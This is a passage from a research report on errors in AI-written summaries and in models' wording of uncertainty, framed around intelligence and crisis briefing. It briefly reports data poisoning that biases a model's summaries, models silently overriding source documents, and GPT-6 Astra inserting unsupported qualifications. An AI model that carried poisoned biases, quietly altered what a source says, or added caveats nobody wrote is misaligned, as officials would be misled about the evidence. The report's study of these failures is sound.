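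An adversary can exploit that uniformity. Caballero and Jenkins cite research in which attackers corrupted a model's training data so that its summaries favoured the attackers' point of view. Spies have long tried to influence individual analysts, but by corrupting a widely used model they could influence many readers at once.

The Cipher Brief offers the most hopeful version of the argument. Staffs condense information because they can't handle the volume, and AI relieves that pressure, so analysts could deliver a searchable record of their work, including the hypotheses they rejected, instead of a finished document. This would be the opposite of uncertainty absorption because the evidence would accompany the conclusion. An editor could use the record to check a draft, and a briefer could use it to answer a president who asks how anyone knows this. But an official with 45 seconds to read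 a paper will still read a summary instead of searching the record.

Caballero and Jenkins's comparison needs figures for both sides and some knowledge of what officials do with the uncertainty that reaches them. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of how uncertainty passes through systems built on language models, found a reasonable amount of research on individual users and much less on institutions. It mainly recommends controlled studies of what people do after reading a statement of uncertainty, because most people, if asked, will say they prefer to be told.

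## Measurements of what models add, drop and overstate in summaries

Summary errors are easier to measure for models than for staffs. Anyone can give a model a document and check its summary against the original, and researchers have done this thousands of times, mostly with hospital records and scientific papers. A model can make few errors of one kind and many of another, so researchers need to count hallucinations, omissions and overgeneralisations separately.

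### Counting unsupported claims

Researchers usually score a summary's faithfulness by splitting it into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and looking for each claim in the source text. According to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a method called FActScore introduced this kind of scoring, and researchers have typically used it on narrow tasks such as short biographies.

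A summary of the Orlem report might read, "Six missile launchers left Orlem overnight with their warheads, likely for an exercise." This sentence makes four claims: six launchers left, they left overnight, they carried warheads, and the likely reason was an exercise. The report supports all of these except the claim about warheads.

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

A researcher who scores whole sentences would give the same text 0%, because its only sentence contains an error. Adding five true but trivial claims would raise the claim-level score to 8 out of 9, or 89%, without removing the error about the warheads. So two published rates are comparable only if the researchers counted the same units, and neither rate measures how serious the errors were.

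Most large studies use a second language model as the judge, because people are too slow. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a human annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries, and several models then judged the same sentences. The best, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. The worst, a much smaller model, disagreed on up to 29%.

A judge's errors are a problem when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 30 sentences in 1,000 are unfaithful and the judge is wrong 10% of the time on faithful and unfaithful sentences alike. It will flag 27 of the bad sentences and 97 good ones, so the researcher will report a rate of about 12% when the true rate is 3%. Purpose-built detectors don't solve this yet. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that they still have ample room to improve, and that simply asking a language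 model for a verdict works about as well as many of them.

Hallucination rates also depend on which documents the models summarise. The company Vectara ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarising a fixed, private set of articles. It has since replaced the set with a harder one meant to challenge the most advanced models, so a model's rate on the new set can't be compared with another model's rate on the old one.

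Some of the more useful recent figures come from hospitals, where doctors can check a summary against the patient's record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Kahl and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians found 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-generated chart summaries, so at most 3.4% of the summaries contained one. It also cites Williams and colleagues (2025), who found hallucinations in 42% of the emergency department summaries that GPT-4 wrote. The two studies used different records and reviewers, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to better models.

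Other recent results are less encouraging. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026; a different Williams) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for healthcare providers, patients or payers. Unsupported claims were the main fault in all three models' summaries. This may be because a model writing for patients has to explain things that the trial record leaves unexplained, and can add unsupported claims when it does. A model writing for a minister with no military background similarly has to explain things that its sources don't.

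### Why omissions are harder to count

The clinicians who found 5 hallucinations in the 147 chart summaries also found 46 omissions. Omissions are harder to find because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out, they leave nothing in the summary to inspect. The reviewer has to start from the source text and decide which facts the summary should have included.

Lin and colleagues divide this judgement into salience and coverage. They define salience as the probability that a clinician would have included a sentence's content in the summary. Coverage is whether the model's summary contains that content. Their program ranks all sentences in the patient's record by salience, keeps the top 100 and removes those that the summary covers. The remaining sentences are candidate omissions.

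Researchers estimated the importance of sentences in hospital notes from what clinicians had included in past summaries. They used a model to compare each of 2.9 million sentences, from 5,000 admissions, with the summary a clinician had written at the time. The summaries directly stated only 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. The researchers then trained a second program to predict which sentences would be included.

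To test the result, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 further admissions and showed two board-certified clinicians the ten strongest candidate omissions for each. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. When a language model judged importance instead, the clinicians confirmed an average of 3.3 in the same summaries. Both figures depend on where the program looked, so neither is the true number of omissions, and requiring both clinicians to agree would have given lower figures.

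A crisis staff could in principle train such a program on old briefings, but the program would learn the old staff's habits. If earlier editors routinely cut the source list and the dissents, it would rate both as unimportant. Nuclear crises are also rare and differ a great deal from one another, whereas hospitals have thousands of admissions to train on.

Karkehabadi and colleagues avoid this by having someone choose the important fact in advance. Their program changes only that fact in the source text and measures whether the summary becomes less probable, using the same kind of probability a model computes when it writes. If "low confidence" in the Orlem report were changed to "high confidence", the summary "Six missile launchers have left Orlem, likely for an exercise" would remain about as probable, which suggests that it doesn't contain the confidence level in any form. Changes that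 don't affect the source's meaning can still affect the result.

Deciding in advance which facts a summary should keep may be easier in intelligence than in medicine, because ICD 203 already lists much of what a reader should learn about a judgement. A tester could mark the matching lines in each report before any model sees it, then count how many the summary keeps.

### Model-written and human-written situation reports

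The published test closest to crisis briefing comes from disaster relief. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 261 model-written situation reports with 121 from humanitarian organisations, including the UN's relief coordination office, the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation and UNICEF. A situation report is a dated, attributed document that summarises needs, actions, gaps and key figures for responders. The reports covered Cyclone Idai (2019), the Kerala floods (2018), and Hurricane Irma, Hurricane Maria and the Puebla earthquake (all 2017).

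The models worked from much poorer material than the professionals did. For each day of a disaster, Kumar gave two DeepSeek models, V4 Pro and V4 Flash, up to 400 English-language tweets and asked for a situation report. One prompt was generic, and the other defined 15 kinds of information the report should contain and asked for a heading for each.

Kumar derived these 15 "slots" from the 56 professional reports on Idai. A model listed the types of information in each report, a program grouped similar ones, and Kumar reviewed and merged the 25 most common groups. The slots include casualties, displacement, food, access for aid workers, sourcing, and the report's date and issuer. A judge model scored each slot 1 if the report covered it, 0.5 if the report covered it partly, and 0 if it was absent. The report's completeness was the average of these scores.

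By this measure the models did about as well as the professionals. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best combination of model and request scored 0.827 on Idai, against 0.821 for the human reports. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the three other judges all put the humans ahead. The judges also read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, and 30 of the 56 professional reports on Idai were longer than that. When Kumar had 12 long reports from the three main disasters rescored in full, their average score rose by 0.056, which is several times the model's lead.

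The figures in the reports gave a very different result. Kumar extracted the numbers from the model and official reports and matched them by day. The model reports contained 11% of the official figures on Idai, 5% on Irma and 9% on Maria. For deaths, injuries and missing people, the shares were 33%, 52% and 13%. Only about 15% of the numbers in the model reports appeared in the official report for the same day.

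Most of these numbers came from the tweets. Between 85% and 90% of them matched a number in that day's tweets, and 24 of the 25 matches that Kumar checked by hand were genuine. Kumar didn't check the unmatched ones by hand, so they could be sums, rewordings or hallucinations. Most of the official figures weren't in the tweets. The program found 14% to 20% of them there, and even that overstates the share, because 21 of 25 such matches were coincidences.

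A report can have something sensible under every heading an experienced reader expects and still contain few of the facts that a response depends on. A stronger model could not have supplied those facts, because they were in documents that nobody had given it. As with any selection error, an editor who compared the draft with its source text would find little to correct.

The model reports also included their date, issuing organisation and similar details less often than the professional reports did. This was true in all 12 combinations of disaster and judge, with gaps of 0.20 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. An official who receives two versions of a report on the launchers needs these details to know which is newer.

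A crisis staff would give its model better material than tweets, so the percentages themselves wouldn't apply there. The study also can't show whether people or models condense better, because the two worked from different sources. The 15 slots don't record hedges. Professional reports did mark unconfirmed figures, but the codes for this were split among several small groups, none of which made the top 25. A report that stated a rumoured death toll as fact could therefore score as high as one that called it unconfirmed. The human check on the judges was also limited. Kumar, who had approved the slots, scored 100 items alone and agreed with Gemini on 91.

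BERTScore, a common automatic measure, rates a generated text by how close its meaning is to that of a human-written reference. For the three main disasters in Kumar's study, reports with higher BERTScores tended to be less complete. A competition for automatic situation reports nevertheless bases half of its ranking on BERTScore. A ministry that chose a briefing tool by this kind of score might well pick the wrong one.

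### Overgeneralisation in summaries of science

The main evidence on overgeneralisation comes from summaries of scientific papers. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and 600 covered 100 full medical articles.

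Two coders marked the conclusions of every original and every summary as either restricted or generalised. A conclusion counted as generalised if it did at least one of these things:

- It made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call this a generic.
- It put a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people in the study.
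- It recommended an action.

A third coder, who didn't know which texts came from models, marked 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

In one case, the original reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the period, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the word "safe".

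The table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts, which all ten models summarised. The right-hand column gives the results when the researchers told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means they didn't run that combination.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
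| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The often-quoted range of 26% to 73% is the difference between a model's share and the originals' 20%. The 26% is for DeepSeek with a plain request, and the 73% is for LLaMA 3.3 with a request for accuracy. Six of the ten models generalised significantly more often than the abstracts did. The Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. Most of the newer models were worse than the older ones.

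Asking models for accuracy raised the overall odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracy may backfire, as telling a person not to think of a pink elephant does, but they stress that nobody has tested this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76%. Many chat interfaces don't let the user change the temperature, and even where they do, an officer in a hurry would probably type "be accurate" rather than look for the setting.

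The study also compared the models directly with people, which few studies have done. Experts who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service that summarises medical research for doctors, had covered the same 100 articles. Their summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times those for the human summaries. The human writers were unusually careful experts writing for other experts, and a university press office would probably have done worse. However, an earlier study that Peters and Chin-Yee cite found the best adapted models preferable to medical experts for completeness and correctness.

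Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the coding detects changes in wording but cannot distinguish an exaggeration from a reasonable inference. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and scientists go much further in their discussion sections. Readers also expect a summary to interpret the results. On this view, the models are marked down partly for providing that interpretation.

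Some of the study's examples support the objection. In one, an abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated with" fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated with" about the same population. The coders counted this change, but it would be unlikely to mislead a doctor. So the 89% for LLaMA 3.3 is not the share of its summaries that were dangerous.

The objection is weaker for intelligence, because analysts have already drawn the inference and reviewers have approved it. If a model draws a further one, nobody has reviewed it, and the minister can't tell whether it came from the analysts or the model. The *Journal Watch* summaries also count against Grawitch's argument, because their writers were trying to be useful to doctors too and didn't broaden the conclusions.

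The coding rules transfer poorly to a crisis, because a switch to the present tense is seldom the problem in a report about launchers. Losing a place or a date is more serious. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes test documents built to provoke this error. One states that the use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter, and a careless summary reports only that use rose 12%. That omission changes the fact itself, so Grawitch's objection doesn't apply. The same test would be easy to write with garrisons in place of client groups.

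### Newer models and the opposite error

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on the models of late 2026. Grawitch tried the three requests on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not reliably produce the same generalisations. The test covered only one article and two models, and Grawitch calls it anecdotal.

A follow-up by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), *Generics in science communication*, suggests the opposite. They asked laypeople, scientists and models to rate how widely generic claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" apply and how credible they are. Laypeople gave higher ratings than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave higher ratings still. A model that rates broad claims highly may be more likely to write them, though rating a sentence and summarising a paper are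 different tasks.

The best recent evidence suggests that some new models have the opposite fault of hedging too much. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review, then counted the qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported. In paragraphs that analyse results, the human authors wrote 0.04 of these per 100 words and GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30. GPT-6 Astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 8%. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no unsupported qualifications.

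The number of unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added any. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning review, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as when it wrote for reviewers. This request, made in late 2026, led the model to hedge more, whereas a similar request in early 2025 had led most models to make stronger claims. The two results don't contradict each other, because revising a paragraph is a different task from summarising it, but an editor can't assume that the next model will err in the same direction as the last.

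Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. They found that most of its retractions were justified, because the authors had overstated something, but that a careful reader would have learned nothing new from most of the qualifications it added.

In a briefing, a caveat that no analyst wrote is a kind of hallucination. Suppose a model adds to the Orlem summary that the satellite image "does not by itself establish" that the launchers left. The caveat is true, but an official may think it is the judgement of someone who studied the image, and give a fairly solid report too little weight. Invented caveats also make the real ones harder to notice.

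*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and harmless, also leads them to override what a document says without telling the reader. In a crisis, this would do the most harm when a report is surprising and correct, because a model that changes it to be closer to what is normally true removes what the official needed to know.

### Summarising documents and finding the news

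Some much higher error rates come from a different task, answering questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on this task. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

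The Sofia Globe's *Study* reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of the answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that 81% of answers had a problem when minor faults were included.

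These percentages measure errors in answers to news questions, not hallucinations in summaries. To answer a news question, an assistant has to search, choose among the results, work out which are current and attribute each fact, and an error at any step counts against the answer. Someone who pastes in a single report has already done most of these steps. Likewise, the 5 hallucinations in 147 hospital summaries are not evidence that a model can be trusted with an open question.

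A crisis staff could easily confuse the two tasks, because both can happen in one chat window. An officer pastes in the Orlem report and gets a faithful summary, then asks how often the brigade has exercised in March. The model answers from a web search or its training, in the same confident prose. If the summary and the answer end up in one paragraph of a briefing, the reader can't tell that the answer came from a much less reliable process.

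### What has changed and what nobody has measured

Performance on the search task improved during 2025. In the BBC's first test, published in February, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, compared with 37% in the October study. The hospital figures suggest that summaries of supplied documents have also improved, with hallucinations falling more than omissions. Omissions appeared in 47% of GPT-4's summaries and hallucinations in 42%, but in the 2026 evaluation clinicians found nine omissions for every hallucination. If that pattern holds elsewhere, editors who mainly look for false statements are checking for the less common fault.

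Provenance remains weak, at least in the DeepSeek models that Kumar tested in August 2026. Whether overgeneralisation has become less common is unknown.

None of these studies used classified reporting, and if intelligence agencies have run their own tests, they haven't published them. Contradictions between intelligence reports probably matter more than secrecy, since a model condenses a secret report in the same way as an open one. Suppose one report places missile launchers on the road and another places them in their sheds. A summary that mentions only the first report passes a claim-by-claim check, because a source supports every claim in it. The usual faithfulness score therefore doesn't measure whether a summary leaves out conflicting evidence.

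The score also cannot show when several reports trace back to one informant. The hospital records come closest to a test with many sources, averaging nearly 600 sentences per admission from many separate notes. But the people who write those notes are describing the same patient and trying to help, so the records don't test how models handle sources that deliberately deceive.

There is even less evidence on how people perform, which is the other half of the comparison that Caballero and Jenkins asked for. Medical experts broadened conclusions less than three models did, but those models are now old. Professional situation reports on the three main disasters scored between 0.71 and 0.85 for completeness, so people leave things out too. No one has published a figure for how many caveats an intelligence staff drops on an ordinary day or in a crisis.

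A staff could measure what a model adds, drops and overstates with fairly little effort. Kumar recommends trying a reporting tool on past emergencies and comparing its reports with professional ones of the same type. For intelligence, invented cases might work better than declassified ones, because a model's training data may include how the Cuban missile crisis ended. The testers would write a set of contradictory reports, mark the caveats that a summary must keep, and give the same set to a model and a team of analysts to summarize by the same deadline.

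## Measurements of how models word uncertainty and risk

A summary can keep every fact in a report and still change how sure the reader feels. Suppose a model condenses the Orlem report and keeps the launchers, the garrison and the caveats, but writes that the launchers are "very likely" on an exercise, where the analysts wrote "likely". Under the intelligence community's table of terms, this lowers the implied chance that the launchers are doing something else from 20–45% to 5–20%.

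A model that summarises an assessment has to carry over the analysts' uncertainty, while one that drafts a judgement or answers a question has to express its own. Most research concerns how models express their own uncertainty, so it applies more directly to the CIA's planned "coworkers", which will help draft key judgements, than to a tool that only shortens text.

### When a word is calibrated

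A phrase is calibrated if the things it describes occur as often as readers take it to mean. Suppose an agency uses "likely" for ten judgements, and its readers take the word to mean a 70% chance. Someone later checks how many of the ten proved right:

calibration gap = share that proved right − probability that readers assumed

If seven of the ten proved right, the gap is zero and the word was calibrated. If only four did, the gap is −30 points and the readers were too confident. If all ten did, the gap is +30 points and the readers worried too much about the alternatives.

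Ten judgements can reveal only a large error. Even if every "likely" event had a 70% chance, the agency would get six, seven or eight right only about 70% of the time, and four or fewer about 5% of the time. Researchers therefore usually test models on hundreds or thousands of quiz questions with known answers, which are easier to score than forecasts but much less like the agency's judgements.

People also differ in the probabilities they attach to the same word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, cites studies in which people used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A word that is calibrated for one reader can therefore mislead another, unless an institution fixes its meaning, as ICD 203 is meant to do.

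### Models' phrases and human usage

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared what uncertainty phrases mean to people with what they indicate in a model's answers. They drew on decades of psychology studies for the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then had several models answer questions in science, medicine and mathematics and express their certainty in words. For each model, a program assigned each phrase the number that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right.

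The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on science questions.

| Phrase | Probability people attach to it | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| very likely | 85% | 36% |
| sure | 83% | 84% |
| likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

A person would read "very likely" as much stronger than "I think", but GPT-4o's answers containing "I think" were right more often than those containing "very likely".

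The 0% doesn't mean that every "likely" answer was wrong, because the fitted values aren't frequencies. The program had only 300 training questions from each set, so some phrases may have appeared rarely. It also made the values for similarly spelled phrases more alike, which could have pulled "likely" towards "unlikely". The results are convincing evidence of a mismatch with human usage, but not of the exact numbers.

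In seven of eight pairings of a model and a question set, the confidence people read into the model's wording still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where a randomly chosen right answer sounded surer than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 41% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Newer models also sounded poorly matched to their accuracy when nobody asked them to hedge. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small program on human ratings to score how confident an answer sounds. On a set of hard factual questions, the average gap between how sure GPT-5-mini sounded and how often it was right was 48 points. Telling it to hedge when unsure cut the gap to 34 points. The same instruction cut the gap for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, from 30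 points to 19.

### Models' phrases and their own confidence

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently. Staff could then learn to interpret its wording, as they learn that one colleague's "fairly sure" is more reliable than another's. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 11 sets of questions.

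A model's confidence in a sentence was estimated by asking the same question again several times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If two of ten did, the confidence was 80%. The confidence for a phrase was the average across all the sentences that used it.

Within one set of questions, this average predicted the confidence of new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the average from one set to another, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. An officer who learned what "probably" means in GPT-5's economic reports would therefore have a poor guide to what it means in its military ones.

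The phrases also had very similar averages, so a reader could learn little from which hedge a model chose. Most models ranked their phrases in roughly the same order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation) fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Larger models used their phrases more consistently than smaller ones, but distinguished less between them.

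A weakness of this measure of confidence is that a model that repeats the same mistake ten times counts as fully confident. The measure compares a model's words with its behaviour, so the two can match even when the model is wrong about the facts.

### Putting given numbers into words

A third experiment is closer to summarising because the uncertainty is in the material given to the model. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine mostly small models lists of 100 risk estimates for events such as a flood or a cancer. A list might begin 0.08, 0.06, 0.12. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was.

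These two choices resemble the distinction between likelihood and confidence in ICD 203, although an intelligence analyst's confidence also depends on the quality of the sources. The score ran from 0 to 1 and was higher when a model used stronger words for higher numbers, but it did not measure how often the events happened.

GPT-5.4, by far the strongest model in the test, scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its words were on average within 8 points of the probabilities that experts attach to them. But it scored only 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. All of them repeatedly used "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", regardless of how widely the estimates varied. Giving them the exact likelihood and certainty values instead of the list of estimates didn't help, which suggests they had trouble with the wording rather than the arithmetic.

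The test itself probably accounts for part of the low score, because it penalised models for leaving phrases unused even when those phrases didn't fit. Even the least certain lists of estimates were fairly narrow. For an event with a 50% chance, the estimates typically fell within about 7 points of the centre, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange description. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used a different measure of certainty, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

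These studies compared models' wording with human ratings, repeated answers and supplied numbers. They found that models express the difference between sure and unsure better than the degrees of certainty in between, and two also found that a phrase's meaning can change with the task. The main exception is GPT-5.4's handling of likelihood, which is encouraging for summaries of reports that give probabilities as numbers.

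If models treat confidence levels in summaries the same way, they could change "low confidence" to "some uncertainty remains", and few editors would mark that as an error. But a model can also copy the analysts' words, which takes no skill at calibration, so it might do much better on a summary than on a quiz. None of these experiments, or the studies of medical summaries and disaster reports, measured how often models keep "low confidence" and recorded dissents when they condense intelligence assessments.

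### Why models word uncertainty badly

Developers train a model in several stages, and Ulmer and colleagues find possible causes in three of them.

A model first learns from a large body of text, in which hedging varies by genre. In the collections that Ulmer and colleagues examined, "100%" was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people declaring absolute certainty. Phrases that were common in these texts also tended to be common in models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. This moderately supports a link between training text and word choice, but developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it contained these texts.

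Developers then train the model on example conversations. In three of four public collections of these, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, though in most collections the largest group of phrases was neutral or ambiguous. This shows only that a model could learn overconfidence from such examples.

The best-supported cause is the training stage in which developers reward answers that people prefer. The rewards come from a reward model, a program that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. Ulmer and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged ones negative scores. Models that had not gone through this stage also had a weaker bias toward emphatic phrases. Measuring the reward itself and comparing models with and without the training comes much closer to showing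 a cause than counting words in a collection of text.

Another study in the survey found that the confidence percentages that models stated became better calibrated after the same training. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, was too cautious when Liao and colleagues asked it to revise scientific paragraphs, adding many unsupported qualifications. The evidence about rewards comes from older models, and developers may since have changed what they reward.

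The wording of a request also affects how models hedge. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and told them to play different roles, such as an employee who wants to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen speaking to a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it only in words or only in percentages. When speaking to a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and percentages. Their calibration varied greatly from role to role.

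People also hedge more with their superiors. But if an aide asks a model for a summary "for the president", the number of hedges could change for a reason unrelated to the evidence, and the president would have no way to know.

### Lives saved and lives lost

How a report describes a risk can also change a model's advice. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. People tended to choose the certain option when told it would save 200 people, but to gamble when told it would let 400 die, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

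Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran a version of this test on models. In four scenarios (an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire), each model chose between a guaranteed option that would save a third of what was at risk and a gamble that would save all or none of it. Every scenario appeared in both gain and loss wordings. In some runs, the model could first read up to four short cards about the options, covering topics such as costs, timing and the worst case.

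The table shows how often each model chose the safe option with no cards, and how the gap between the two wordings changed with four cards. The researchers calculated the gaps from unrounded figures.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
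| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

More information reduced the gap in five of the six models, but this result may overstate how much information helps. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they could have pushed a model towards the safe option without making it less sensitive to wording. The researchers also gave the scenarios and cards to 198 students. Those who read at most one card chose the safe option 19 points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. But the students saw each topic in only one wording and always in the same order, so the figure isn't a fair basis for judging whether people or models are less sensitive to wording.

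All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and answered without the reasoning step that many newer models go through first. This step may matter a great deal. Chandramouli and Gernand report that *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, found that conversational models were sensitive to whether risky choices were worded as gains or losses, and that reasoning models were not.

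Reasoning didn't remove the problem when models gave advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios for *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* about decisions in health, finance, careers and law, such as whether to start a treatment. For example, one version of a scenario gave a 60% chance of success, and another gave a 40% chance of not succeeding. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

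Stating the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed the models' answers in 32.4% of cases. Of these changes, 98% were to or from "uncertain", and answers switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of all cases. Most often, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success and advised against the action when it read the chance of failure. Staff who tested a model only for reversed advice would therefore conclude that the wording had almost no effect.

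The rate was highest for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, at 63%. It was 33% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before they answer, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B. The task may explain the difference from the risky-choice result, since a model can calculate that two gambles are equal, but no calculation determines when a 60% chance is high enough to say "yes". None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

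Chance explains only a small part of the changes. In a smaller test with three of the models, two answers to the same wording differed 7% of the time, and answers to different wordings differed 34% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities together, the answers differed 7% of the time. This precaution is easy to take because one sentence can state both a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure.

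In a crisis, the wording would often come from whoever wrote the report. One analyst might write that talks have a 40% chance of success, and another that they have a 60% chance of failure. An aide who asks a model whether to recommend withdrawing embassy staff could get "uncertain" with the first wording and "yes" with the second. These experiments also do not show which wording a model chooses when it writes a summary. If the report gave the total number of people, a model could change "200 will survive" to "400 will die" and the summary would still pass any fact-check.

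### Guessing and admitting ignorance

When a model doesn't know something, the clearest way to express its uncertainty is to say so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test from a company that compares models, measures how often they do. It asks factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, and gives the models no documents to consult. The company calls its measure the "hallucination rate", but it is closer to a rate of guessing:

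guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate varies widely among leading models. In October 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the company reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate also appears to depend on a model's effort setting, which controls how long it reasons. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. An officer who uses a model through a government portal may not know which effort setting it uses.

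OpenAI's models have improved on this measure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor. The later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean the models got worse, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

A model with a lower guessing rate can still give more wrong answers, because the rate leaves out the questions that a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, for a rate of 50% and 10 wrong answers. Another answers only 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 15% of the rest, for a rate of 15% and 12 wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates in the test, at 8%, but would be a poor choice for briefing a minister.

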